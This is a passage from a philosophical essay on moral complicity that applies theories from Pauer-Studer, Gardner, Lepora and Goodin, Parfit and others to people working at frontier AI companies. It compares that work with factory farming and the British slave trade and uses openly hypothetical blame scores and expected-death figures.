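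Pauer-Studer's example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS courts. During the war he investigated embezzlement and unauthorised killings in the concentration camps. He arrested the head of the Gestapo at Auschwitz for 2,000 murders and persuaded an SS court to order the arrest of Adolf Eichmann for misappropriating diamonds. After the war, he complained to an American interrogator that he had investigated war crimes just as the Americans were doing. But the highest authority over his court was Heinrich Himmler, who had ordered the worst of those crimes and whom no court could prosecute. Pauer-Studer concludes that Morgen could not coherently describe himself as a judge who served justice. She holds him complicit because he helped run a system that had made justice impossible, and she denies that belonging to the SS would alone have made him complicit.

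The same reasoning applies to much less terrible institutions. A safety researcher at Anthropic might describe her job as making sure AI is safe before anybody uses it. That description is coherent if her findings can delay a release. But if the company releases every model on schedule whatever she finds, she is not doing the job she describes, however good her research is. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence doesn't settle which case she is in, because a standard that nobody has met yet may still be possible to meet.

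Pauer-Studer's test works best on people who describe their work in flattering terms. An engineer who says he builds dangerous systems for the money gives her no such description to refute. To find him complicit, she has to rely on her further claim that anyone who acts within a practice confirms its standards. This claim comes close to the simpler principle that everyone with a professional role in an organisation is complicit in what it does. She rejects that principle as too strong, since some people stay in their posts to subvert the organisation. Her account also offers no obvious way to compare the engineer with the cook.

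### Making a difference through someone else

The legal philosopher John Gardner found it puzzling that anyone could be complicit in a wrong without having affected it. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), he argues that accomplices and principals both make a difference, and that accomplices make theirs through the principals. A shopkeeper who knowingly sells arsenic to a poisoner, for instance, contributes to the death by contributing to the poisoner's act. On this view, a man in Ohio who privately hopes that OpenAI will win the AI race is not complicit, since his hopes have no effect.

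On Gardner's view, failing to prevent a wrong can also make someone an accomplice. It often doesn't, because people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's. But a senior researcher may have the standing to stop a reckless training run. If she says nothing, she might share responsibility for the run even though she did no work on it.

Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replied to Gardner with the example of US government lawyers who wrote memoranda defending harsh interrogation after the September 2001 attacks. He thinks much of the abuse would probably have happened even if they had refused. The lawyers mostly made it easier to carry out a policy that others had made, and in some cases they may have approved interrogations that had already taken place. Yet he thinks the torture taints them. He also points out that the law can treat someone as an accomplice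 for giving a burglar a spare set of tools, even if the first set doesn't break and the spare has no effect on the burglary.

Kutz concludes that an accomplice's act only has to be of a kind that might have helped. Lawson (2013) goes further, holding that people who knowingly participate in a collective harm are to blame whether or not they contribute causally. Gardner's side can answer the Dresden example without giving up causation, by saying that a bomb helped to burn a house even if the next plane would have burned it anyway. It is less clear whether that answer works for contributions as small as one employee's. But the dispute between Kutz and Gardner matters little for most technical staff. A company hires people because it expects their work to help, so nearly all of them do something that at least might make a difference.

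### Helping knowingly

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin think that Kutz runs together two ways of being involved. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door has contributed to the troop's project, but has not joined the troop. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, hold that contributing is enough for complicity, and that three conditions are jointly sufficient:

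1. The person contributes to somebody else's wrong, and does so neither involuntarily nor by accident.
2. She knows that she is contributing, or her ignorance of it is her own fault.
3. She knows that what the other person is doing is wrong, or her ignorance of that is her own fault.

On Lepora and Goodin's account, a contributor can be complicit without wanting the wrong to happen. Their account can therefore include people whom Kutz's principle may not cover, such as an engineer at a chip supplier. He may not intend to take part in Anthropic's project, but he can still know what Anthropic will do with the chips.

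Lepora and Goodin's most detailed case comes from the refugee camps that formed after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The army that carried out the genocide controlled many of the camps and used the refugees as a human shield. Lepora and Goodin describe how the UN refugee agency had militia leaders draw up the food distribution lists, which made it easy for the militias to divert food. Aid organisations knew their help would strengthen the killers, so Lepora and Goodin judge them complicit. They also think the organisations were right to provide medical help at the height of the cholera epidemic, because the good it did outweighed the wrong of contributing to the militias' power.

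A safety researcher who thinks the AI race is wrong could likewise admit that she is complicit, because her work helps the company sell its models, and still deny that she ought to leave. In Lepora and Goodin's view, this is more honest than saying she does nothing wrong because she means well.

The main difficulty with their account is that it makes so many people complicit. *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation* (Brock, 2016) applies it to shoppers who buy clothes made in sweatshops, and argues that they are complicit in several ways at once. Lawford-Smith reaches a similar conclusion about many of these shoppers. By the same reasoning, anyone who has read and believed Hubinger's warning and still pays for a chatbot is complicit in the AI race. Lepora and Goodin can accept this, because for them complicity means only that a person has a case to answer. But if millions of people are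 complicit, we learn very little about any one of them from that fact alone, and need to know how complicit they are.

### From joint wrongdoing to connivance

Lepora and Goodin distinguish accomplices from co-principals, whose actions are part of the wrong itself. In *On complicity and compromise: a précis*, they say that each co-principal bears full responsibility for the outcome and shares it with the others. The table lists most of their categories, roughly from closest to most distant involvement. The examples are invented, on the assumption that the race to superintelligence is wrong.

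| Involvement | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full joint wrongdoing | People share a plan and all do the same thing | Probably none in a real company |
| Conspiracy | People agree on a plan, whoever carries it out | Executives decide to race |
| Co-operation | People share a plan and do different parts of it | The heads of pretraining and computing prepare a training run |
| Collusion | People co-operate in secret | Managers hide a dangerous test result from a regulator |
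| Complicity by collaboration | Someone follows the plan without making it her own | An engineer dislikes the race but meets its deadlines |
| Complicity simpliciter | Someone knowingly helps in another way | A supplier's engineer designs chips for the training run |
| Condoning | Someone forgives the wrong | A director excuses a breach of the safety rules |
| Connivance | Someone looks the other way | A colleague notices the breach and ignores it |

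Lepora and Goodin also discuss consorting, which means keeping company with wrongdoers, and contiguity, which means staying close to them. Like condoning and connivance, these count as complicity only if they might contribute to a wrong. A manager who has broken a safety rule is more likely to do it again if he learns that nobody reports breaches, so a colleague who ignored the first breach may have contributed to the second.

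People with the same skills can be either contributors or co-principals, depending on whether their work is itself part of the wrong. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a blog post that summarises the book, compares a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm with consultants who install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. The researcher contributes to any harm that follows, but the consultants are co-principals because their work is part of the tracking. If the wrong in frontier AI is exposing the world to danger, the people who train a dangerous model are co-principals, while the people who supply their chips only contribute.

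Someone higher in the table isn't always more to blame. Lepora and Goodin discuss a case in which Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. If Jim shoots her, he does something worse than Sam does, because he kills somebody. But Sam is more to blame, because he acted freely and Jim acted under duress.

### The four factors

To say how much blame an accomplice deserves, Lepora and Goodin name four factors: how bad the principal wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for contributing, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. They call the result pro tanto blame, which means blame as far as the complicity goes, before anyone weighs it against the good she does. They write it simply as a function of the four factors. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives it as arithmetic:

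blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

How bad a wrong is does not depend on the wrongdoer's character or beliefs. If a company endangers everyone, helping it is equally bad whether its chief executive is a cynic or sincerely believes he is saving the world.

A person's responsibility for contributing to wrongdoing depends on whether she acted voluntarily, whether she knew that she was contributing, and whether she knew that the principal was doing wrong. If any of these is entirely missing, she bears no responsibility and deserves no blame. For example, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint isn't to blame, because she doesn't act voluntarily. However, ignorance doesn't reduce a person's responsibility if it is her own fault.

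How much someone contributes to a wrong depends partly on how central their act is. Lepora and Goodin define centrality as the share of possible routes to the wrong on which the act is necessary, with each route weighted by its probability. Suppose burglars have a 60% chance of using the front door, a 30% chance of using a window and a 10% chance of using the roof. Giving them the only key to the door has a centrality of 0.6. Contribution also depends on proximity, which is how many further choices and accidents lie between the act and the wrong, and on whether anyone can reverse the act. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have already downloaded.

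The accomplice's part in the planning matters too. Plan-makers decide what the group will do, and plan-takers carry it out. Some plan-takers adopt the plan as their own and adapt when something goes wrong, while others do only what it requires. In Lepora and Goodin's example, a scientist who helps to plan a nuclear bomb and one who does a technical job on it purely for pay are both complicit, but they play very different parts.

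All these judgments depend on what people could expect when they acted. A researcher whose promising experiment fails has still contributed, since she could reasonably have expected it to work. This partly answers the puzzle of how to compare her with a salesperson who happens to close a huge contract, because we should compare what each could have expected to achieve rather than what each achieved.

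An employee can also share her company's purpose to a greater or lesser degree. She may want her work to build superintelligence, beat a rival, cure cancer and pay off her mortgage, but only some of these are the company's purposes.

### Scoring five jobs

The scores below are invented. They run from 0 to 1, and the badness of the wrong is 1 for everyone, so the highest possible result is 2. The purpose in question is building superintelligence quickly. The contribution scores compare kinds of job and don't divide a job's effect among the thousands of people who may do it.

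| Job | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of pretraining | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.53 |
| Product engineer | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Safety researcher | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Engineer at a chip supplier | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Cook in the canteen | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.003 |

The head of pretraining scores highest because he knows the danger, makes the plans and wants them to succeed. If anything, the formula understates his blame, since it is meant for accomplices and he is probably a co-principal. The product engineer builds the features that bring in revenue, but has less reason to think about where the money goes. The safety researcher knows as much as the head of pretraining, but contributes much less to the race. The chip engineer contributes more than the safety researcher, though less directly, and probably knows less about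 the danger.

That order seems reasonable, but small changes produce strange results. Suppose the cook reads about AI every evening and longs for superintelligence. His responsibility and shared purpose both rise to 0.9, and his blame rises from 0.003 to about 0.82. By the formula, he now deserves nearly twice as much blame as the safety researcher, although he has only made lunch, because shared purpose is added separately, regardless of how much he contributed.

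Badness is missing from the second half of the formula too. Suppose a teenager gleefully helps a friend to dodge a bus fare, a wrong with a badness of 0.001. If he scores 1 on everything else, his total is 1.001. Someone who freely but reluctantly supplies an essential weapon for a massacre, without sharing the killers' purpose, scores exactly 1. So the formula makes the teenager slightly more blameworthy. This conflicts with Lepora and Goodin's own principle that the badness of contributing derives from the badness of the wrong. One could try to avoid the conflict by giving less weight to shared purposes that are less bad, but it is simpler to change the formula:

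blame = responsibility × badness × contribution × (1 + shared purpose)

In this version, sharing the purpose can at most double the blame for what a person contributes. The teenager scores 0.002, the enthusiastic cook scores about 0.02, and the five jobs stay in the same order. Someone who delights in a massacre may well be terrible even if he only held a door, but that is mostly because of his character and very little because of complicity.

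Neither version includes a rule for combining the parts of contribution. Almost every company in the race needs advanced chips, so the chip engineer's work may be necessary on nearly every route to superintelligence. If centrality counts for much more than proximity, his contribution could be 0.9 instead of 0.4. On the original formula, he would then score 0.50, higher than the safety researcher. The numbers are useful for finding out which assumptions a ranking depends on, but not for deciding whether those assumptions are right.

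The safety researcher's score also leaves out most of what she would say in her own defence. The formula measures only pro tanto blame, so contribution can't fall below zero, and any reduction in the risk of catastrophe from her work is missing from the table. For the same reason, an aid worker in the Rwandan camps could have a high score and still be right to stay.

### An employee who wants the company to slow down

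Suppose an engineer called Maya works on pretraining. She signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter and would be glad if every company slowed down now. Until they do, she keeps helping to make the next model more capable.

Maya doesn't want AI to kill anyone. If a participatory intention had to aim at the harm, she would not be complicit under Kutz's principle, but neither would anyone else in the industry, including the executives. Kutz's defective car is a better test of whether it must aim at the harm than Dresden, where the crews set out to burn a city. The car's manufacturer wanted to sell cars, and presumably nobody there hoped for fires. If a designer who knew about the fuel system is still complicit, it must be enough to intend the project that carries the risk. This view is also more plausible. Friends who help a drunk man start his car want him to get home safely, but they are still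 taking part in drunk driving.

Maya might describe the project more favourably, as building useful software. Pauer-Studer warns against letting people choose how their own actions are described, because those who fear blame will pick a favourable description. It is true that the drunk man is driving home, but that description leaves out his drunkenness, which makes the driving wrong. A fair description of Maya's project has to include the danger, if she knows about it. Salomone-Sehr (2024) puts this more simply in a talk also titled *Complicity*, where he defines complicity roughly as taking part with others in carrying out a wrongful plan. A plan can be wrongful because it is reckless, even if everyone involved hopes it will end well.

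Maya still intends to take part in the AI race even though she wants it to slow down. A pilot who had written to his member of parliament to oppose bombing cities would still have intended to drop his bombs on Dresden. Maya wants different rules for the industry, but at work she wants the training run to succeed. It would be different if she were secretly trying to make it fail, because she would only be pretending to do her part.

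On Gardner's account, her complicity depends on what she helps the company do. Her code helps it build the next model sooner, and her signature may make a slowdown slightly more likely. Even if the letter succeeds, her code will have contributed to whatever the company did before then.

Under Pauer-Studer's test, Maya can coherently say that she builds powerful models and wants a law to slow everyone down. A factory owner can likewise coherently support a tax on all polluters while his own factory pollutes, because he doesn't claim to run a clean factory. But Maya can't coherently say that her job is to keep AI development at a safe pace when her team measures success by how quickly the next model improves.

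Lepora and Goodin would find Maya complicit, but they would also count her attitude in her favour. She accepts the company's plan without adopting it, so she is a collaborator in their sense. She may share its purpose of building a good model, but not its purpose of building one as fast as possible. Suppose her responsibility is 0.9, her contribution 0.5 and her shared purpose 0.2. A colleague who writes the same kind of code has the same responsibility and contribution, but he can't wait to beat Google, so his shared purpose is 0.9. With a badness of 1, the original formula gives Maya 0.63 and her colleague 1.26, twice as much. The amended formula gives 0.54 and about 0.86. The smaller gap seems fairer, because both have done the same amount to bring the danger closer.

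## Contribution when thousands take part: factory farming and AI

On Gardner's account, Maya is complicit only if her code brings the next model closer. She might doubt that it does. Thousands of other people are working on the same thing, and if she had spent the year growing tomatoes, the model might have come out on the same day. People in large industries often defend themselves in this way. Their argument has three steps:

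1. If I took no part, the harm would be just as great.
2. So my taking part harms nobody.
3. Taking part in something harmful is wrong only if one's own part harms somebody.

An employee could argue that she does no wrong because one person among thousands makes too little difference to matter, even if nobody would replace her. But each of the others could argue the same, which would mean that they could cause a catastrophe together without any of them doing wrong. Most philosophers agree that this can't be right, though they disagree about which step of the argument is false.

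### Two gunmen and a thousand torturers

In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit rejects the last step of this argument. Suppose two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If the argument were sound, neither would have done wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

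This principle needs a limit, because the victim would also have lived if the two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, and Astaire had nothing to do with the death. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In a large industry there may be many such groups. If a project needs 20,000 of its 25,000 staff, any 5,001 of them could stop it by leaving, and there is no reason to pick one set of 5,001 over another. Parfit saw that his rule needed an addition for cases like this.

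In Parfit's most famous case, a thousand torturers have a thousand victims. Each torturer used to turn up the current on one victim a thousand times, by a tiny amount each time. Now each presses a button that turns up the current once, by the same tiny amount, on all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as he used to. He believes that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer still causes a great deal of suffering, spread over a thousand people. Someone who denies this can still condemn the torturers for what they do together. Similarly, if an AI employee raised everyone's chance of dying by one in a million, nobody would notice the change, but it would cause about 8,200 expected deaths.

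Parfit shows that dividing the total harm in these cases equally among the people who cause it can lead to terrible choices. Suppose it takes four people standing on a platform to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. Four volunteers are already on their way, and you could either join them or save ten other people by yourself. If you join, your equal share of the rescue is twenty lives, which looks better than ten, but the ten will die and the miners would have been saved without you. Now suppose that only three volunteers are coming, and that you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the miners' rescue would be only twenty-five lives, so equal division favors saving the fifty, but then all hundred miners will die.

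Parfit later changed his mind about groups. In a rough draft called *What We Together Do* (1988), he argues that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people together do. Only individuals deserve blame, and whether they do depends on what each had reason to believe. A gunman who didn't know about the other had every reason to think he was killing somebody. If the two agreed to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would. The hardest case is two gunmen who have made no agreement but each know for certain that the other will fire. Parfit thinks whether they deserve blame may depend on their motives.

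AI researchers are more like the gunmen who made an agreement. They often choose an employer because of who else works there, so each good researcher who joins or stays makes it easier for the company to keep the others.

### Who takes part in factory farming

Factory farming is a good test of the argument, because millions of people take part and most of them contribute very little. People slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year worldwide, probably most of them from industrial farms. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) reports that the number of meat chickens hatched in the United States rose from 8.32 billion in 1997 to 9.62 billion in 2017. A typical bird, bred to grow so fast that it often has trouble walking, spends about 40 days in a crowded shed. Some people think a chicken's suffering matters too little for any of this to be wrong, but those who think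 it is wrong still have to decide whom to blame.

An American chicken company usually owns the hatchery, the feed mill, the slaughterhouse and the birds. Its executives choose the breed and set most of the conditions in which the birds live. Contract growers own the sheds, often financed with large loans, and raise the birds for a fee. Slaughterhouse workers hang, kill and cut up the birds, supermarkets order the meat, and shoppers buy it. A grower may raise hundreds of thousands of chickens a year, while a shopper eats perhaps 25. The shopper therefore has the strongest case for saying that her choices make no difference. If she should still expect her purchases to matter, the growers and the companies can hardly argue that what they do makes no difference.

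### One chicken in twenty-five

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, thinks the argument goes wrong at the start, because a shopper can't be sure that the harm would be just as great without her. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on the farm, but one in every 25 leads to an order for 25 more birds. A shopper doesn't know whether her purchase will trigger an order, so for her the chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer is 1 in 25. The expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher replaced each bird he sold. With crates of 100, she would have a 1 in 100 chance of causing 100 chickens to suffer, so the expected effect would still be one chicken.

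Kagan then corrects one detail, since the purchase that triggers an order does not always make a difference to it. If 67 people buy a chicken today, the butcher orders two crates, and he would still have ordered two if any one of them had stayed at home. That includes the fiftieth customer, who triggered the second order, because the next customer would have become the fiftieth. If exactly 50 people buy a chicken, however, any of them could have prevented the second order. A purchase therefore makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. A shopper who knows nothing about the total should still put the chance of this at 1 in 25.

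Kagan treats the harmless torturers in the same way. Suppose someone asks a victim after every turn of the switch whether he is in pain. He says no at the start and yes at the end, so his answer must change at some turn. At least one turn therefore makes a difference he can notice, and any torturer might be the one who makes it. Each torturer's chance is small, but Parfit had already warned against ignoring small chances when the stakes are high, arguing that a nuclear engineer should care about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

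Kagan admits that his reply depends on the shopper not knowing whether her purchase will make a difference. If a reliable informant tells her that 66 other people will buy a chicken today, she knows that her purchase will change nothing. In that case Kagan has no objection to her buying one, apart from any bad example she may set.

### Slack in the supply chain

Shoppers may know more than Kagan assumes. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month. He always sells between 14,000 and 16,000 and gets rid of the rest. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One purchase could cause him to print 5,000 more shirts, but only if he sells exactly 18,001, which almost certainly won't happen. The chance is far below 1 in 5,000, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

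Budolfson thinks meat reaches shoppers through a long series of similar buffers. For instance, supermarkets sell out-of-date meat for dog food, and many ranchers raise as many cattle as they can afford to, even if the price changes slightly. He concludes that a single purchase almost certainly has no effect on the farm.

Isaacs and colleagues cite the economists Norwood and Lusk's estimate of 0.76 for chicken, which means that if people bought a million more chickens, farmers would raise about 760,000 more. The figure is below one because the extra demand raises the price, and other people then buy a little less.

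Isaacs and colleagues use this to estimate the effect of a single purchase. If a million purchases add 760,000 birds, they add an average of 0.76 of a bird each. One purchase could have far less effect only if others had more, and a shopper usually has no reason to think that hers has less. She also doesn't know how many chickens other people will buy, so she can't tell how far away the next threshold is. Isaacs and colleagues model a shopper who is 95% confident that Americans will eat between 9.58 and 9.62 billion chickens this year. Given her uncertainty, the expected effect of buying one more is at least 0.68 of an additional chicken.

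This estimate holds even if shops waste chickens, because a shop that always orders a thousand more than it expects to sell still orders more when it sells more. If information about demand gets lost between the shop and the farm, that weakens the effect of a million purchases just as much as the effect of one. In practice, one purchase might very occasionally help to keep a barely profitable farm open for another day, which can mean another day of suffering for 40,000 birds.

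Isaacs and colleagues have the stronger argument. Budolfson is right that no formula guarantees an effect of one chicken per purchase, and Richard's customers do have almost no effect. But we know this only because Budolfson gives us Richard's sales figures, and shoppers don't have such precise information about the country's chicken farms.

AI companies have thresholds too. A training run might start a week late because one team missed a deadline, or start on time even though another team was two days behind. Most of Maya's working days won't make this kind of difference, but a few may. The effect she should expect depends mainly on how much the industry would slow down if many people left. If the supply of chips limits progress far more than the supply of staff, a thousand resignations might change little, so she should expect hers to change very little. Some employees have inside knowledge,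 like the shopper with an informant. An engineer who knows that managers have already decided to drop her project can be fairly sure that finishing it won't speed up the race.

### Helping without making a difference

An act might count as help even if it has no chance of making a difference. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, discusses a woman who votes for Hillary Clinton but doesn't think her vote will decide the election. The woman still sees voting as a way to help Clinton win, and Nefsky believes she is getting something importantly right.

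On Nefsky's account, an act can make progress towards an outcome without settling whether it happens, as long as the act isn't superfluous. Roughly, an act isn't superfluous if the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. In another of Parfit's cases, a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for a thousand thirsty soldiers. As long as the cart might end up short, each pint helps, even though no soldier would notice an extra thousandth of a pint. Once the cart is full, another pint is superfluous because it would spill onto the ground.

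If Nefsky is right, AI researchers help the race along as long as a lack of research might still slow it down. That would support Gardner's view that accomplices contribute causally, and nobody would have to show that the next model would have come later without Maya. Fanciullo, in *What is the point of helping?*, doubts that helping in this sense gives anyone a reason to act. The doubt is reasonable when someone is deciding what to do, since a person who knows that her pint will change nothing may well ask why she should carry it to the cart. It is less of a problem for blame, because a person who knowingly helps with a wrong shows how little he cares about its victims, whether or not his help makes a difference.

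### Workers with few alternatives

A slaughterhouse worker may hang 25 live chickens on the line in about a minute, as many as a shopper eats in a year. Yet few people would blame him thousands of times as much, mainly because of what he would lose by refusing. The shopper can buy beans instead, while the worker may have no savings, a family to feed and no other job available in town. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, he contributes a great deal but bears less responsibility for contributing, because he has so little choice. Having so little choice is usually an excuse, but it can become a justification if the alternative is bad enough, such as his children going hungry.

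A lack of alternatives excuses people only for what they do because of it. A worker who kicks the birds for fun isn't excused, since he could keep his job without kicking them. A grower who owes a million dollars on his sheds can't easily stop raising chickens, but he may have had other choices before he took out the loan. If he did, he is more to blame for signing the contract than for carrying on with it, unless the company misled him about what he would earn.

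Few AI researchers are in this position. Resigning may cost them shares worth millions of dollars, but that is not the same hardship as losing a home. An engineer on an American H-1B work visa has a better excuse, because she generally has only 60 days after leaving to find another sponsor or some other way to stay in the country. A cook or cleaner at an AI company may find it harder still to leave, but may also have less need of an excuse, because they contribute almost nothing to the race.

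### Votes and firing squads

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern measure how close an outcome came to depending on one person's act. Her degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would have made her act decisive. If her act was not a cause of the outcome, her responsibility is 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. If one voter had changed her mind, he would still have won by 10 to 1. But if five other voters had switched sides, he would have won by only 6 to 5, and her vote would have been decisive. So *k* is 5, and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If he wins by 6 to 5 instead, any of his six supporters could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each supporter's responsibility is 1. The five who voted against him have no responsibility for his win.

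These numbers are not shares of a total, since they add up to 11/6 after the unanimous vote and to 6 after the close one. They also do not reflect some differences that seem to matter. The only voter in a 1–0 election scores 1, and so does each of the hundred people on the winning side of a 100–99 vote, although the hundred may reasonably feel they share the responsibility with many others.

Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility a person should expect before she acts. It is the average of her responsibility across the situations she considers possible, weighted by the probability of each. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle contains a live bullet. The man who has it bears a responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others bear none. If each thinks he is equally likely to have it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern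 add that the calculation can use the beliefs a person ought to have had, to allow for culpable ignorance.

Blame in this technical sense differs from blameworthiness because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternatives. They have no doubt that President Truman was, by their definitions, partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But they think whether he acted wrongly also depends on what else he could have done.

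### Three answers for one AI employee

Suppose Maya is one of 25,000 employees at the frontier AI companies, who all contribute equally. Together they create a 10% chance of killing everyone, or 820 million expected deaths. Suppose also, for simplicity, that nobody replaces an employee who leaves.

Dividing the total equally gives 820 million ÷ 25,000, or 32,800 expected deaths each.

Another way to measure Maya's contribution is by how much she speeds up the work. Suppose it takes five years to build superintelligence, and that losing 1% of the staff would slow the work by 0.4%. Maya is 0.004% of the staff, so without her the work would take 0.0016% longer, or about 42 minutes. If an extra year of safety research would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, a year's delay would prevent 82 million expected deaths. At that rate, a 42-minute delay would prevent about 6,560.

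Suppose the project needs at least 20,000 of its 25,000 staff. On the Chockler–Halpern measure, Maya's responsibility for the launch is then 1/5,001, because 5,000 others would have to leave before her departure could stop it. The launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone, so her degree of blame for extinction is about 1 in 50,000. Chockler and Halpern do not convert such figures into deaths, but for comparison, multiplying this one by the world's 8.2 billion people gives about 164,000.

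| Method | Expected deaths for Maya | Total for all 25,000 staff | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 32,800 | 820 million | How could we split the total evenly? |
| Marginal speed-up | 6,560 | 164 million | What would change if she left? |
| Chockler–Halpern | 164,000 | 4.1 billion | How close was the launch to depending on her? |

Only the equal shares add up to the right total, because they are the total divided equally. They are useful for splitting a bill, such as compensation after a smaller disaster. But as Parfit's example of the miners shows, Maya can't use them to work out what her leaving would achieve.

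The marginal figures add up to much less than 820 million because when one engineer leaves, her colleagues can take over her most urgent tasks, but if all 25,000 left, the work would stop. Maya needs the marginal figure when she decides whether to resign, but it is also the figure most sensitive to disputed facts. It falls to zero if safety researchers would learn nothing from the extra time. About 5,000 people die of all causes in 42 minutes, so if superintelligence would have saved them, as Bostrom hopes, most of the benefit of her leaving disappears.

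The Chockler–Halpern figures add up to half of humanity, which is another reason not to treat them as shares. They depend on how many people the project could spare. If it needed all 25,000, each employee would have a responsibility of 1 for the launch. If any one of them could finish it alone, each would have a responsibility of 1/25,000, the same as an equal share. The measure would be most useful to somebody organising a walkout, who needs to know how many people have to leave before one more departure would stop the launch.

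None of the three numbers measures how much blame Maya deserves, and blame doesn't shrink just because more people are involved. If two gunmen kill one man together, each is a murderer. American courts often reason similarly about compensation. Chockler and Halpern note that if two people throw rocks and break a bottle worth $100, the owner may be able to recover the full $100 from either of them.

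The marginal figure is still the strongest objection to the claim that one employee makes no difference. Even if it were a thousand times too high, Maya's five years of work would cause more than six deaths in expectation. Defending her on the ground that her work has no effect would require some reason to think that the true figure is zero or that her work saves lives, and the fact that 42 minutes is a very short time is not enough.

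## "Someone else would do it": from the slave trade to the AI race

The estimate that Maya's work causes 6,560 expected deaths assumed that nobody would replace her if she left. In practice, her manager would look for a replacement. "If I don't do it, someone else will" is among the most common defences of work in a harmful industry, and people use it to make two different claims. Maya may mean that another engineer would take her job, or that another company or country would build the same system if her company closed down.

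Either claim can be true without the other. A company can replace a cook within a week even if it has no competitors. A brilliant weapons designer may be impossible to replace, but a rival country with its own designers could still build the same bomb a few months later. The British slave trade is a good test of both claims because historians know a lot about who took part and what other countries did after Britain stopped.

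### Who took part in the slave trade

In September 2026, historians led by William Pettigrew of King's College London published the Register of British Slave Traders, a database of people who invested in the trade between the 1560s and its abolition in 1807. *Monarchs, MPs and merchants* (Conn, 2026) counts 10,500 investors, including more than 100 members of parliament, over 1,000 women and 45 clergymen. *New database of 13,000 British slave traders goes online* (Collins, 2026) gives a higher total and notes that many were ordinary people who hoped to better themselves. The historian Lawrence Goldman objects in *Register of British Slave Traders* (2026) that the project brands innocent women and children as traffickers. A child who inherited shares had certainly done nothing wrong, but an adult who bought them helped pay for the trade, although a slaving company could usually have found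 another buyer.

Partnerships of four to six merchants ran most voyages, according to Discovering Bristol's *Bristol slave traders and the trade*. One partner, known as the ship's husband, bought the trade goods, fitted out the ship and wrote to the captain. Underwriters insured the voyage. In *Thoughts upon the African Slave Trade*, Newton recalls a crew that threw more than a hundred captives into the sea when water ran short. The owners would have borne the loss if the captives had died on board, but the crew hoped to make the underwriters pay. He almost certainly means the *Zong*, whose crew did this in 1781.

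John Newton, who had captained slave ships before he became a clergyman, publicly confessed his part in the slave trade in a pamphlet of 1788. He estimated that at least 8,000 seamen left British ports for Africa each year and that about 1,500 of them died. Merchants still found crews, because men and boys kept coming to the ports from the surrounding country to replace the dead. An ordinary sailor could therefore say truthfully that someone else would go if he didn't.

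Captains were harder to replace. Slavery and Remembrance's *British Slave Trade* explains that merchants paid them well, with bonuses for a successful trip, because profits depended on their experience and judgement. But there were many of them, with about 779 active in Liverpool between 1785 and 1807, according to the encyclopedia article *Liverpool Slave Trade*.

In 1754, Newton was about to leave on his fourth voyage as captain when he suddenly fell ill and handed the ship to another man. If he had resigned on principle instead, the ship would presumably still have sailed. But the replacement was worse for the owners. In an earlier autobiography, Newton wrote that the new captain died on the voyage, along with most of the officers and many of the crew.

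Newton never excuses himself by saying that another captain would have done the same work. He says he had no scruples about the trade at the time, but still describes himself as an accessory to the misery it caused. On a voyage he made as mate, the ship left Africa with 218 captives, and the crew buried 62 of them before reaching South Carolina. Newton helped to keep those people in chains, even though plenty of other men would have taken his place on that ship.

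### Whether France took over

William Wilberforce faced the national version of the argument when he spoke against the slave trade in the House of Commons on 12 May 1789. Defenders of the trade warned that if Britain gave it up, France would take it over. Wilberforce called this weak and absurd. The Peel Web's *Debates on the slave trade* reproduces his speech, in which he gave several replies that are easy to confuse with one another.

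One reply is the moral objection that the same reasoning would permit robbery, murder and "any crime which any one else would have committed if we did not". The other replies are predictions. Wilberforce thought France was too enlightened to take up the trade just as England was giving it up, and that a British example would encourage the French to stop. He therefore held that Britain, by carrying on, was guilty both of the trade itself and of leading France to continue it. If the French expanded anyway, he expected them to pay more for captives and probably to buy their trade goods from British manufacturers, so they could not fully replace the British.

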